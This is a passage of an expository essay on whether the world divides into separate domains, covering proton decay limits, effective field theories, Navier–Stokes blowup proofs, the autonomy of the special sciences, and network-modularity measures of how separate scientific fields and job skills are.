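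Super-Kamiokande, a detector in Japan, is a large tank of water with light sensors that can record the faint flash from a single decay. *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2020) used 27.2 kilotons of the water, which contain about 9 × 10³³ protons. Its 450 kiloton-years of data showed, at 90 per cent confidence, that a proton's lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion is more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. If the lifetime were exactly that long, about six protons would have decayed in this way during the search, though the detector would have missed some of them. For decay into a muon and a neutral kaon, *Search for proton decay via p→μ+K0 in 0.37 megaton-years exposure of Super-Kamiokande* (2022) set a limit of 3.6 × 10³³ years. The newest search, *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026), looked for decays that produce two neutral pions and found no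 significant excess over the background.

At the 2020 limit, a human body would lose on average at most one proton to this decay in a million years, so forecasts about people can ignore it. But searching for the decay still tests ideas about energies a hundred trillion times the mass of the W. A boundary between scales can therefore be practically perfect for prediction and still let through information about much higher energies, if a process breaks a rule that everything else obeys and experimenters watch enough protons.

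The suppression might also disappear under special conditions. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that a magnetic monopole, a heavy particle that many grand unified theories predict but nobody has found, would make nearby protons decay at rates typical of the strong force. If they are right and monopoles exist, proton decay is a rare coupling, and the limits measured in a tank of undisturbed water don't show how fast it could happen near a monopole.

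The hierarchy problem is a different kind of difficulty, and it concerns the mass of the Higgs boson, which is about 125 GeV. A particle of mass M that couples to the Higgs shifts the square of the Higgs mass by an amount proportional to M². If M is 10¹⁶ GeV, the shift could be around 10³² GeV², or somewhat less if the coupling is weak. The measured square is only about 1.6 × 10⁴ GeV², so some other contribution would have to cancel the shift to roughly one part in 10²⁸. If the cancellation were off by one part in 10²⁶, the Higgs would be about eight times heavier.

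This does not contradict the decoupling theorem, which allows high-energy physics to change the constants of the low-energy theory, including the Higgs mass. Once physicists have measured the mass, they can predict collisions without knowing how the cancellation comes about. If no very heavy particle couples to the Higgs, there is nothing to cancel. But if one does, the mass is extremely sensitive to details at high energy, and physicists would need those details to explain its value.

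Decoupling also requires a gap between scales, and some systems have none. At exactly the temperature where a magnet magnetizes, it has patches of aligned atoms of every size, from a few atoms up to the whole sample. Wilson's method still works there because it moves from each scale to the next, but no single size separates the details from the broad behaviour.

### Do effective theories show that the world has layers?

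In 1993 Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber concluded from effective theories that the world is "layered into quasi-autonomous domains", each with its own fundamental laws and its own ontology, or list of what exists. They also argued that there is no final theory, only an endless series of effective theories. Part of their case was that nobody can work out the complicated low-energy world from a simpler high-energy theory without measuring something at low energy.

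Few philosophers have accepted all of this. Castellani's *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* points out that effective theories are equally compatible with a fundamental theory underneath them. *Bottoms Up* (2022), a study of an effective theory that extends the Standard Model, reports that Nick Huggett and Robert Weingard saw effective theories as tools for extending the reach of physics, and that Stephan Hartmann thought they had a role, alongside other models and theories, in the search for new physics. Jeremy Butterfield, in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), found it unclear what Cao and Schweber intended.

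Alexei Grinbaum attacked the autonomy of the layers more directly in *On the eve of the LHC* (2008), calling it "in itself doubtful". He argued that decoupling is a mild empirical claim that could break down. He also quoted the physicist Gian Giudice, who called effective theories "a powerful realization of the reductionist approach". The hierarchy problem has since become part of the dispute. Porter Williams argued in 2015 that the Higgs mass violates the autonomy of scales and so counts against Cao and Schweber. *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024) argues that their picture fails even without the Higgs, because an effective theory by definition cannot settle what exists.

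Fermi's theory partly supports both sides. For decades physicists could only measure his constant, as Cao and Schweber would expect, but they can now derive it from the W boson's mass and coupling, as a reductionist would expect. The theory's error at 0.106 GeV is two parts in a million on either view. A planner deciding what to leave out needs that number and can ignore the question of which layer is fundamental. But the critics are right that the number applies only to this pair of theories. Similar boundaries around chemistry, biology or psychology would need their own evidence.

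### Fluids that leave the range of their own equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids with friction. Mathematicians and physicists mean slightly different things by them. The physics blog post *Which Navier-Stokes equation do you use* (2020) explains that the equations are exact for an ideal fluid that is continuous at every size, but physicists can also derive them from the statistics of molecules. Derived this way, they are an effective theory. Lecture slides by the physicist Kovtun place them in a series, after the Euler equations, which leave out friction, and before the Burnett equations, which account for sharper variations in the flow.

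In 2015 Hong Liu's group at MIT derived the Navier–Stokes equations using Wilson's approach, starting from symmetries and zooming out. The physicist Michael Landry told Quanta Magazine that the equations are "very much an approximation", and the new derivation lets physicists calculate some of what they omit. For example, Luca Delacrétaz found that the random motion of particles makes heat spread more slowly than expected at first. In water the effect is far too small to measure.

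Until 2026 nobody knew whether a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In September OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved that it can without any force. Computers have checked versions of both proofs.

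The flow in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts from rest and develops a vortex. Fluid spirals inward and escapes along the axis, so the vortex can keep contracting. As it contracts, the radius of its core shrinks as the square root of the time left before the blowup, and its speed grows without limit. Around the core lies a ring where the vortex joins the slower fluid outside, and keeping the vortex going there would take an infinite outside force. The solution adds ripples in the ring. An exponentially small force starts each ripple, which then grows by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid. The ripples carry momentum from place to place, which replaces the infinite force. They must become ever finer and briefer as the vortex shrinks.

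Large scales strongly affect small ones in this flow, and the idea is older than the AI proofs. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to build a blowup from layers, which Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The mathematician Terence Tao described the method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao 2026). It starts with a smooth flow, adds a small correction made of much finer ripples, then adds still finer ripples to the result, and so on. Tao (2026) also explained that the coarse flow amplifies the fine ripples exponentially, with "barely any feedback" in the other direction. Just before the blowup, the ripples take over and become the coarse flow for the next stage. The large scale thus strongly affects the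 small one with little influence in return, as in Fisher and Ando's second theorem, until the small scale has grown enough to dominate. In OpenAI's vortex the small scale also affects the large one, since the ripples help to sustain the vortex that feeds them.

Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof without an outside force works differently. As Tao (2026) summarized it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they used a computer to build an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar, and then proved that an exact solution lies close by. A discretely self-similar flow keeps turning into a smaller and faster copy of itself. If each copy is half the size of the one before, then under the Navier–Stokes equations it moves twice as fast and lasts a quarter as long. If the original lasts three seconds, the copies last 0.75 seconds,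 0.19 seconds and so on, and infinitely many stages finish within four seconds. Each copy has half the energy of the one before, so the total energy never has to grow.

Tao had shown much earlier that conservation of energy is not enough to rule this out. Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, altered the equations while keeping energy conserved and constructed a flow that blows up. The flow works like a machine that builds a smaller copy of itself and passes its energy to the copy. Quanta Magazine's *A Fluid New Path in Grand Math Challenge* (2014) reported that Tao had needed a delay at each step, because viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, destroys a flow whose energy is spread thinly over many sizes.

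The equations would stop describing real water before the blowup. The scaling in OpenAI's proof gives rough numbers if its unspecified numerical factors are set to one. With a second left, the core of the vortex is about a millimetre in radius and moves at about a millimetre per second. With a millionth of a second left, it is a micrometre in radius and moves at a metre per second. With a picosecond left, it is a nanometre in radius, or about three water molecules, and moves at a kilometre per second, close to the speed of sound in water. The equations assume that water is continuous and incompressible. The first assumption fails at the scale of a few molecules, and the second is no longer a good approximation near the speed of sound. The whole core would then hold about as much energy as a single chemical bond. In the example with copies of half the size, the core shrinks from a millimetre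 to a nanometre in about twenty stages, and the stages after that don't correspond to anything in real water.

Before these proofs, the mathematicians Kerr and Oliver wrote that if singularities do form, the description of small-scale flow "must be missing essential physics". Engineers already assume this description is incomplete. In Kovac's *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Florian Schaefer of New York University says that the equations have "a certain regime of validity" and that what matters is whether they are good enough within it. Kovac adds that the flow in the proof is too contrived to have much bearing on any real system.

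That is a good reason to keep trusting the equations for pumps and aircraft, but this boundary is less secure than the one around Fermi's theory. In a collision, the experimenter sets the energy and can look up the error in advance, but a flow that starts out large, slow and smooth can by itself carry motion down to sizes where the theory fails. As far as anyone knows, ordinary flows don't do this, but a carefully arranged one does, at least in the equations.

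## Do separate sciences describe separate domains?

Physicists can calculate how far off Fermi's theory will be at a given energy. Economists and psychologists have no such formula for what they lose by leaving out atoms, but they seem to lose very little. Philosophers call every science other than fundamental physics a special science, and they call it autonomous if it can work without the sciences beneath it. If the special sciences are autonomous because the world itself is divided into separate domains, then a list of university departments is a rough map of those domains, and a planner working in one might not need the others.

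### Money and pegs

The best-known argument for autonomy comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), a reply to Oppenheim and Putnam's *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*. Oppenheim and Putnam had tried to define the unity of science precisely and to say how far scientists could attain it. Fodor took disunity as his working hypothesis and argued against the view that every science must eventually reduce to physics. In his strict sense of reduction, economics reduces to physics only if "bridge laws" pair each kind of thing that economists have laws about with one kind of thing that physicists have laws about.

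His example was money. Suppose two coins will each buy a loaf of bread, but one contains more silver. According to Gresham's law, people will spend the coin with less silver and hoard the other. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics. But people have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques, and a physical description covering all of these would be a long list of unrelated things. A bridge law would also have to cover every kind of money people could have used but never did. This is multiple realization, in which many different physical arrangements amount to the same higher-level thing. Fodor thought special sciences exist "because of the way the world is put together", not because human eyesight or patience is limited.

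By 1975, in *Philosophy and our mental life*, Putnam had come to defend autonomy himself. His example is a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high, and a cubic peg with sides of fifteen-sixteenths of an inch. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one because both objects are rigid and the peg's face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Someone who calculated the path of every particle in the peg would get the same answer, but would have trouble finding this reason among the results and would have to start again if the peg were steel instead of wood.

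Fodor also expected the laws of the special sciences to have exceptions whose explanations lie at a lower level. A psychologist may find that guards who hear an alarm go to see what is wrong. A burglar can cause an exception by putting a strong sedative in a guard's coffee. The guard then fails to go for physiological reasons, which the psychologist can sensibly ignore.

### When lower-level detail stops mattering

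Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, denied that multiple realization undermines reductionism. Different cigarettes may cause cancer through different chemicals, he argued, but those chemicals still cause the cancer, so they belong in the explanation even if a smoker doesn't want that much detail. Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, replies that Sober's argument concerns one person's cancer, whereas Fodor and Putnam were asking about smoking in general. But she does not accept strict autonomy either, since the causes that matter most may lie at a high, low or middle level. Whoever is right about explanation, someone who wants fewer cancers can act at both levels, by persuading people to give up smoking or by taking a carcinogen out of the tobacco.

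Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, offers a more exact test than multiple realization. It concerns an outcome E that changes to a few higher-level variables X and changes to a great many lower-level variables Y can both affect. Y is conditionally irrelevant to E if, once X is fixed, no further change to Y compatible with that value of X affects E. For example, the pressure of a gas depends on how its molecules move, but once an experimenter has fixed the volume and temperature of a sealed container of gas, all but a vanishingly small share of the possible arrangements of molecules give the same pressure. Multiple realization requires only that some different values of Y go with the same X.

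This separation of scales also makes effective theories possible. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who pointed out that if scales were not separated, nobody could model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. But conditional irrelevance always concerns a particular outcome, and it is often only partial. Woodward's *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023) gives examples. The Navier–Stokes equations require little molecular information beyond a few numbers such as the viscosity. A theory of cancer that mentions only genes leaves out a higher-level factor, the stiffness of the surrounding tissue, which also affects how a tumour grows. *Autonomy generalised* extends Woodward's account and also allows partial autonomy.

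Woodward's irrelevance, which he defines by what happens when somebody intervenes, is a boundary for planning in only one respect. If a planner cares only about E and has already brought X to the best possible value, it gains nothing by adjusting Y. But changing Y may be the best way to get X to that value. For example, what a banknote will buy does not depend on the chemistry of its ink, given that people accept it as money. A model of the economy can therefore leave out the ink, but a forger still has to consider it, because getting the chemistry right is a large part of getting people to accept the note.

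Exceptions also matter more to a planner than to someone seeking an explanation. Woodward thinks scientists can reasonably leave Y out even though its irrelevance may fail for rare values of Y, or may hold only within the range that usually occurs. US dimes were 90 per cent silver until the mid-1960s, and a dollar's worth contained about 0.72 troy ounces of silver, so the metal was worth less than the coins as long as silver cost less than $1.38 an ounce. For decades it did, and a dime's metal had no effect on what it could buy. In 1967 the price of silver rose past that point. People had already started to hoard the old coins, as Gresham's law predicts, and before long few remained in circulation. This was a rare coupling between a coin's metal and its use as money. Fodor could fairly answer that the price of silver is itself an economic fact, but a mining engineer who finds a cheaper way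 to extract silver can change it.

### A patchwork of laws

Fodor thought that the laws of physics cover everything, even though physics has no term for money. Some philosophers, including John Dupré, doubt this. He argued in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that there is no single correct way to sort the world into kinds and that physics does not give a complete account of causes. Botanists of the time put onions and garlic in the lily family, while cooks treated onions, garlic and lilies as different things, and Dupré thought neither group was mistaken. If he is right, the kinds that different fields recognise overlap in the same objects. Dividing the world by discipline would then not confine a planner's effects to one field, because whatever a plant breeder does to an onion also happens to the cook's onion.

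Nancy Cartwright argues for disunity among scientific laws. Her book *The Dappled World* (1999) opens by describing them as "a patchwork, not a pyramid" (quoted in *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright*, 2014). She thinks that laws describe regular behaviour, and that this behaviour comes from what she calls a nomological machine. The book's chapter *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* defines this as a fairly fixed arrangement of parts with fairly stable capacities, which behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly in a suitable environment.

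The sun and Mars form what Cartwright calls a nomological machine, a stable arrangement that produces regular behavior. Mars follows an ellipse because the sun attracts it and no other massive body disturbs it much. Cartwright calls this lack of disturbance the shielding condition. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers traced the cause to a then-unknown planet, Neptune. Cartwright counts this as a correction to the shielding conditions, whereas many people count it as a triumph for a universal law of gravity.

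People have to build most other nomological machines. Cartwright, in her *Introduction* to a group of essays on the book, points out that engineers screen out every influence they cannot model when they make a microchip, and that physicists do the same when they test a law. She concludes that the evidence supports laws only "so long as nothing interferes". Nobody can calculate the wind's forces on a banknote dropped in a windy square, so she argues that nobody has good evidence that Newton's second law governs its fall.

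If laws are this local, a planner's knowledge may not transfer. A system that has mastered microchips might find no usable laws in a parliament, and so have little to gain from going there. But Cartwright thinks some knowledge still applies outside the shield, because bodies keep their capacities, such as the capacity of one mass to attract another, when they move between arrangements. Outside the shield, people can no longer be sure how those capacities will combine. A planner can often make up for that by trying things and watching what happens.

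A planner can also act on the shield. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon that orbited its asteroid every 11 hours and 55 minutes. Until then the moon and asteroid had been a good nomological machine. The crash shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes. NASA's engineers knew from mechanics that the orbit would shrink, but they could not say by how much, because debris flying off the surface would add its own push, which turned out to be larger than the spacecraft's. Their knowledge was patchy outside the shielded conditions, as Cartwright would expect, but they could still break the shield and get the result they wanted.

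A planner can also put up a shield. Someone who wants the banknote to land at a particular spot can wrap it around a stone, without a theory of the wind. A domain that is regular because of a shield therefore confines only planners who can't reach the shield or get anyone else to move it.

### The case for one set of laws

Cartwright's critics think that she has mistaken the limits of physicists' models for limits of the laws. Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, starts with the hydrogen atom, which has one proton and one electron. Physicists can solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, exactly for this atom, and the energies they get match the light that hydrogen emits. For example, an electron that drops from the third energy level to the second gives up 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. After correcting for the motion of the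 source, astronomers find the same red line in light from distant stars and gas clouds, which nobody has shielded from outside influences.

Hoefer's main argument is that the same few kinds of particle make up matter inside and outside laboratories, so the simplest hypothesis is that the same laws govern them in both places. Cartwright replied that hydrogen atoms meet different influences in different places, and that the equation holds only where physicists can use it to express all the relevant influences. Hoefer thinks this asks too much. By that standard, he would have to derive the explosions in a car engine's cylinders from the equation to show that quantum mechanics holds there, and a believer in universal laws need not think that anyone could do that.

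He concedes that physicists have not yet found the universal laws. General relativity, for instance, treats matter as a continuous fluid, which it is not. If physicists were never going to find better theories, he would accept that Cartwright's picture is more accurate. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar went further and defended present-day quantum theories as nearly true in every domain. Teller (2004), in *How We Dapple the World*, agreed with Sklar that foundational theories are universal in scope, but questioned his rejection of a "pluralist ontology", the view that no single list of what exists is the right one.

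Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, finds no evidence that anything in the special sciences overrides the laws of physics or fills gaps in them. He remarks that any scientist who showed that the laws for microscopic systems fail for macroscopic ones would win a Nobel Prize. Conservation of energy has been tested on the human body, which is about as far from a clean physics experiment as the banknote is. Around 1900 the American chemist Wilbur Atwater kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and measured the energy in their food and the heat they gave off. The two agreed to within about one per cent, and Atwater could confirm that the body conserves energy without modelling what went on inside it.

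Loewer also uses the completeness of physics to argue against Fodor. If physical laws already fix how every particle in an economy moves, he argues, no law of economics can be a further fact about the world. He accepts a weaker kind of autonomy, in which the special sciences have their own concepts and evidence. Biologists could confirm Mendel's laws of heredity without knowing how physics gives rise to them. On this view, the special sciences describe the patterns that stand out to people, so some boundaries between sciences may depend partly on the observer.

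The defenders of unity have the better evidence, although Cartwright, in her *Reply* to three critics, wrote that "the case is still out" and admitted that she sometimes overstates her side. But even complete proof of unity would not show that domains are strongly coupled. The same law of heat flow holds in every room of Simon's building, yet the building is nearly decomposable. Conversely, a world with a patchwork of laws could contain strong couplings wherever a shield fails.

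### Borders between departments

Michael Strevens objects to inferring the structure of the world from the structure of science. He argues that science would look like a patchwork even if one set of laws governed everything, because researchers divide up the work and build narrow models for particular questions. Some borders between fields clearly arise this way. For example, physical chemists and chemical physicists have separate journals but study many of the same molecules.

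Other borders between sciences do roughly match causal boundaries. Researchers have a reason to specialise where coupling is weak, because they can answer questions there without their neighbours' help. Conditional irrelevance can be used as a test, since it should hold across a causal border and fail across one that only divides the work. Citation rates between fields are weaker evidence, because habit and training also affect them. The irrelevance is nearly complete between fluid mechanics and molecular physics, but probably not between psychology and neurobiology. Woodward thinks it plausible that neurobiological variables affect many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables stay fixed.

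Psychotherapists and pharmacologists train in different departments, use different concepts and can do most of their work without each other's theories. Yet clinical trials have found that talking therapies and drugs relieve depression about equally well on average, at least in the short run, and that the two together work better than either alone. A planner that tried to relieve depression with only one of these treatments would therefore do worse than one that combined them.

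## How separate are tasks and fields of knowledge when measured?

Departments are only a rough guide to where coupling is weak. Researchers have looked for better guides in records of what people do, such as the papers that scientists cite and the skills that jobs require. They turn these records into networks of linked points and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.

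### The modularity score

Computer programs that search for such groups always find some, even in a random network. The physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan therefore proposed a score, called modularity, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It compares the share of links inside the groups with the share to expect if somebody rewired the network at random and left every point with as many links as before. The number of links a point has is its degree. For a given division into groups, the score is

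Q = sum over groups of [links inside / all links − (group's total degree / twice all links)²]

Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links. Each triangle has three links inside it and a total degree of seven, because each inside link counts at both ends and the joining link counts once. Each triangle therefore adds 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, to Q, which comes to 0.357. If some links are stronger than others, Q is calculated from the sum of their weights instead of their number. If the joining link has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the total weight and each triangle's total degree are both 9, so Q falls to 2 × (3/9 − (9/18)²), or 0.167.

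| Network | Share of link weight between groups | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles, no joining link | 0 | 0.500 |
| Two triangles, joining link of weight 1 | 14% | 0.357 |
| Two triangles, joining link of weight 3 | 33% | 0.167 |
| The building with four cubicles, divided by room | 1% | 0.490 |
| Ten groups of equal total degree | 30% | 0.600 |

The last row shows that Q does not measure ε. With k groups of equal total degree, Q is the share of weight inside the groups minus 1/k. Q therefore cannot exceed 0.5 for two groups, even if no weight crosses between them, but it is 0.6 for ten groups when 30% of the weight crosses. Newman and Girvan wrote that Q usually falls between 0.3 and 0.7 for networks with strong groups.

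Q also depends only on the current links. Suppose the wall between cubicles A1 and B1 contains a door that insulates as well as the wall when shut. With the door shut, the building scores 0.490, the same as it would without a door. If somebody opens it and heat then passes as easily as it does inside a room, the same division into rooms scores 0.164. The score is therefore evidence about a boundary for prediction. A boundary for planning depends on the gap between V_in, the best result available without crossing, and V_all, the best result available with crossing, and the formula for Q includes neither. Networks of citations or job skills have the same limitation, because they record the crossings people make and provide little evidence about the best one that nobody has tried.

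### Three faults

Random networks can have high modularity scores (Q). In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral considered 200 points joined at random, with about four links each. An arbitrary division into seven groups would put about 8 links inside each group. But so many divisions are possible that a search typically finds one with about 36 in each, which gives a Q of roughly 0.5. A network's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a random network of the same size and density.

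The second fault is the resolution limit. *Resolution limit in community detection*, by Fortunato and Barthélemy, describes a ring of 30 groups, each with five points that are all linked to one another, and with a single link between neighbouring groups. The obvious division into 30 groups scores 0.876, but merging neighbours into 15 pairs scores 0.888, so a program that maximises Q will report the pairs. The pairs score higher because only about 0.73 links would be expected by chance between two neighbouring groups in a network of that size, and there is one. Two groups are at risk of being merged whenever each contains fewer than about √(L/2) links, where L is the number of links in the network. In the nervous system of a small worm, Fortunato and Barthélemy found four groups by maximising Q, and then 15 smaller ones when they searched inside those four.

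Many different divisions of a network can also score almost equally well. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, showed that if a network has 20 equal and sparsely connected groups, merging two of them lowers the modularity score, Q, by at most 0.005. There are at least 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) ways to combine linked groups. In three real metabolic networks, the largest groups had different members in different high-scoring divisions. A researcher can therefore be fairly sure that a network has boundaries without knowing where they are. Good and colleagues also found that the highest possible score depends strongly on the network's size and number of groups, so it is unsafe to compare scores from different networks.

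### Measuring Simon's levels

Modularity gives one number for one way of dividing a network, whereas Simon described parts within parts. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, tried to measure these levels directly. Because tables of real interactions seldom have the neat blocks of Simon's building example, Yang begins by sorting the interactions by strength.

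The example covers 139 industries in the Chinese province of Guangdong. For each pair, the table gives the amount of one industry's product that the other uses per unit of output. Yang put these numbers into five bands, from 0.3 and above down to less than 0.06. The strongest band joined 41 industries into 12 groups. Yang then treated each group as a single point, joined points using the second band, and repeated this with each remaining band. The fourth band brought together all but four industries, and the fifth connected those.

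Yang next calculated the effect of a 10 per cent rise in farm prices. Prices in the six other industries of the same group rose by between about 1 and 6 per cent. The average rise was 4.47 per cent in that group, 2.51 per cent in the larger group around it and 0.124 per cent at the next level, where the calculation stopped because Yang ignores rises below 0.1 per cent. Only 18 of the 139 industries, including farming, were affected.

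Some of this apparent support for Simon's empty world comes from Yang's method. Yang chose the bands by trial and error until the result was useful for the problem, and acknowledges that this is somewhat subjective. Yang's use of averages matters more. In the formula, a price rise passes from one industry to another in proportion to how much the second uses of the first's products. An industry that spends 5 per cent of the value of its output on farm products should therefore have a direct price rise of 0.5 per cent, five times the cut-off. If the industry lies outside the third-level group, Yang's method passes on only the average of 0.124 per cent, and the industry drops out of the count. Yang has not yet compared the calculation with real prices, but plans to.

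### Maps of science

Citations are the largest source of evidence about fields of knowledge. In *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure*, Rosvall and Bergstrom (2007) used 6,434,916 citations that 6,128 journals made in 2004 to articles from the previous five years. They imagined a reader who follows citations at random from journal to journal, and looked for the grouping of journals that gives the shortest description of the reader's path, instead of using modularity. Journals in different fields can share short labels if the reader rarely leaves a field, just as towns can reuse street names because most trips stay within one town.

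The best grouping had 88 fields. Molecular biology, with 723 journals, took up 26 per cent of the reader's time, and the study of friction, with seven journals, took up 0.064 per cent. At each step the reader had a 30 per cent chance of leaving general medicine and a 12 per cent chance of leaving economics, and so stayed about three steps in medicine and eight in economics. In the building with four cubicles, about 1 per cent of the heat that a cubicle exchanges crosses into the other room. The two fields therefore have real borders, but the share that crosses them is 12 to 30 times larger than in the building, where the leakage was already too large for long forecasts.

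Some of Rosvall and Bergstrom's choices affect these figures. They left out citations from a journal to itself, which makes fields look less separate. They also left out *Science*, *Nature* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, because journals that cover many fields create an "illusion of tighter connections among disciplines". This makes sense for showing who reads what, since few readers of the physics papers in *Science* study its biomedical ones. But someone looking for a useful result from another field might well start with those three journals.

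Citations do not always show that one field depends on another. Mathematics is not central on the map, although every natural science needs it, because most of the mathematics that scientists use is much more than five years old. For example, an engineer who uses calculus does not cite Leibniz. Applied fields also cite basic ones heavily and get few citations back, so coupling between fields often runs mainly one way, as in Fisher and Ando's second theorem.

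The number of fields depends on the level of detail. When Rosvall and Bergstrom mapped the 1,431 social science journals separately, they found 54 fields instead of ten. *What drives the growth of black holes* (2025) found 13 clusters and a Q of 0.67 in the literature on that one question, a network of 60,924 papers and 1,378,057 citation links. Guimerà and colleagues' formulas give about 0.12 for a random network of that size and density, or about 0.20 if a few papers attract most of the links, so chance does not explain these clusters. Du (2025), in *Prestigious but less interdisciplinary*, reports a Q of 0.47 for a network of medical knowledge in 1999. Cancer, infections and diseases of the nervous system had their own clusters, while congenital diseases and general symptoms connected different clusters.

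Newer studies also find strong grouping. *Citation importance-aware document representation learning for large-scale science mapping* (2025) built a global map that links papers by similarity, and found dense communities with relatively sparse connections between them. The network was significantly more clustered than a random network of the same density or an ordinary citation network. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) studied biologists who all use computer simulations of many interacting individuals. Ecologists gave 83 per cent of their citations to other ecologists, epidemiologists gave 81 per cent to epidemiologists, and cancer researchers gave 69 per cent to cancer researchers. The researchers shuffled the field labels 1,000 times among papers of the same year and found that chance could not explain this pattern. But an improvement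 in how to simulate individuals might be just as useful to an ecologist as to an epidemiologist, so the gap between these fields may reflect what researchers read more than how useful their results could be to each other.

Citation counts can also exaggerate contact between fields. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) graded about 35,000 citations by how deeply the citing paper engaged with the cited one. About 64 per cent were at the lowest of five levels and 1.1 per cent at the highest. Authors engaged more deeply with work from their own discipline, while their citations of other disciplines were more often for a definition or to support a statement.

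The trends over time are mixed. *The conservative turn in science* (2026) tracked the types of citation that involve each subfield from 1960 to 2025. The share it classes as "completely external" fell from 50–60 per cent to 20–30 per cent, while "completely internal" citations rose from almost none to about 10 per cent. "Cross-external" citations rose from 20–40 per cent to 50–60 per cent, so most of the change was from one kind of external citation to another. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) studied networks of the older papers that a new research area draws on, in which two papers are linked when a later paper cites both. The modularity of these networks declines as the area emerges, because researchers now have a reason to use works from separate groups together. A map drawn before a new area appears can therefore badly underestimate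 later coupling.

### Patents

Sai Yayavaram and Gautam Ahuja (2008) used patents from the worldwide semiconductor industry between 1984 and 1994 to measure how each firm organised its knowledge. They treated two technologies as strongly coupled in a firm if its patents often combined them. Some firms had clusters of technologies with no links between the clusters, some had links between almost all their technologies, and some had clusters with a few links between them. Firms of the last kind, whose knowledge was nearly decomposable, produced more useful inventions, as judged by later citations, and changed their knowledge more easily.

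This supports Simon's view that near-decomposability is a good way to organise a search. It is weaker evidence that the technologies themselves are separate, because firms in the same industry coupled them differently. It also suggests that the clusters were not boundaries for planning, since firms with a few links between clusters did better than firms with none. That agrees with other evidence that unusual combinations of fields sometimes work well.

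### Skills and jobs

Most research on how separate tasks are uses O*NET, a US government database that rates how much each of about 900 occupations needs each of 120 skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge. In *Unpacking the polarization of workplace skills*, Rahwan, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2018) found two clusters in this data, one of social and cognitive skills typical of high-wage jobs, such as negotiation and mathematics, and one of sensory and physical skills typical of low-wage jobs, such as manual dexterity. According to MIT Media Lab's *Skillscape*, the researchers linked skills that tend to matter in the same occupations, after correcting for skills that nearly every occupation needs. The links helped predict which skills workers would use in their next jobs.

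Removing the skills that most jobs share makes the remaining skills look more separate than the jobs are. *Unraveling Human Capital Complexity* (Lee, Jeong and Lee, 2025) kept those skills in and found three groups instead of two, with 41 cognitive skills, 48 physical skills and 31 general skills, such as active listening and coordination. The general skills connected the other two groups. Lawyers, for example, share them with travel guides and printing press operators. *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions* (2026), which covers 10,000 jobs in Egypt, also found fairly isolated groups of occupations with a few skills that bridge them. Customer service in contact centres was one of two skills that each appeared in 27 categories of occupation, the most of any skill.

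The divide also moves when researchers change the list of skills. *Mapping job fitness and skill coherence into wages* used 68 kinds of skill and knowledge but left out O*NET's list of abilities, which includes most of the physical ones. It again found two groups, but with scientific and technical skills on one side and humanities and communication on the other. *Inferring Networks of Interdependent Labor Skills to Illuminate Urban Economic Structure* linked skills that occur together in the same US cities. Its network of 161 broad skills had two lobes, but its network of 322 more specific work activities had little overall structure.

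Networks of tasks and occupations have given very different scores. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) linked tasks with similar descriptions and got a Q of 0.40 for tasks unaffected by AI patents, and 0.37 and 0.30 for two sets of affected tasks. Tasks can have similar descriptions without influencing each other, so these scores are weak evidence about coupling. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (Hilman and Koltai, 2026) linked occupations that ask for the same AI-related skills, using AI-related job advertisements collected from ten countries between December 2025 and May 2026. Q was only 0.030, because many of the occupations require the same few skills, such as Python and data analysis. But about three quarters or more of the advertisements in every country were for technical jobs, so the result doesn't show that AI has connected the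 whole labour market.

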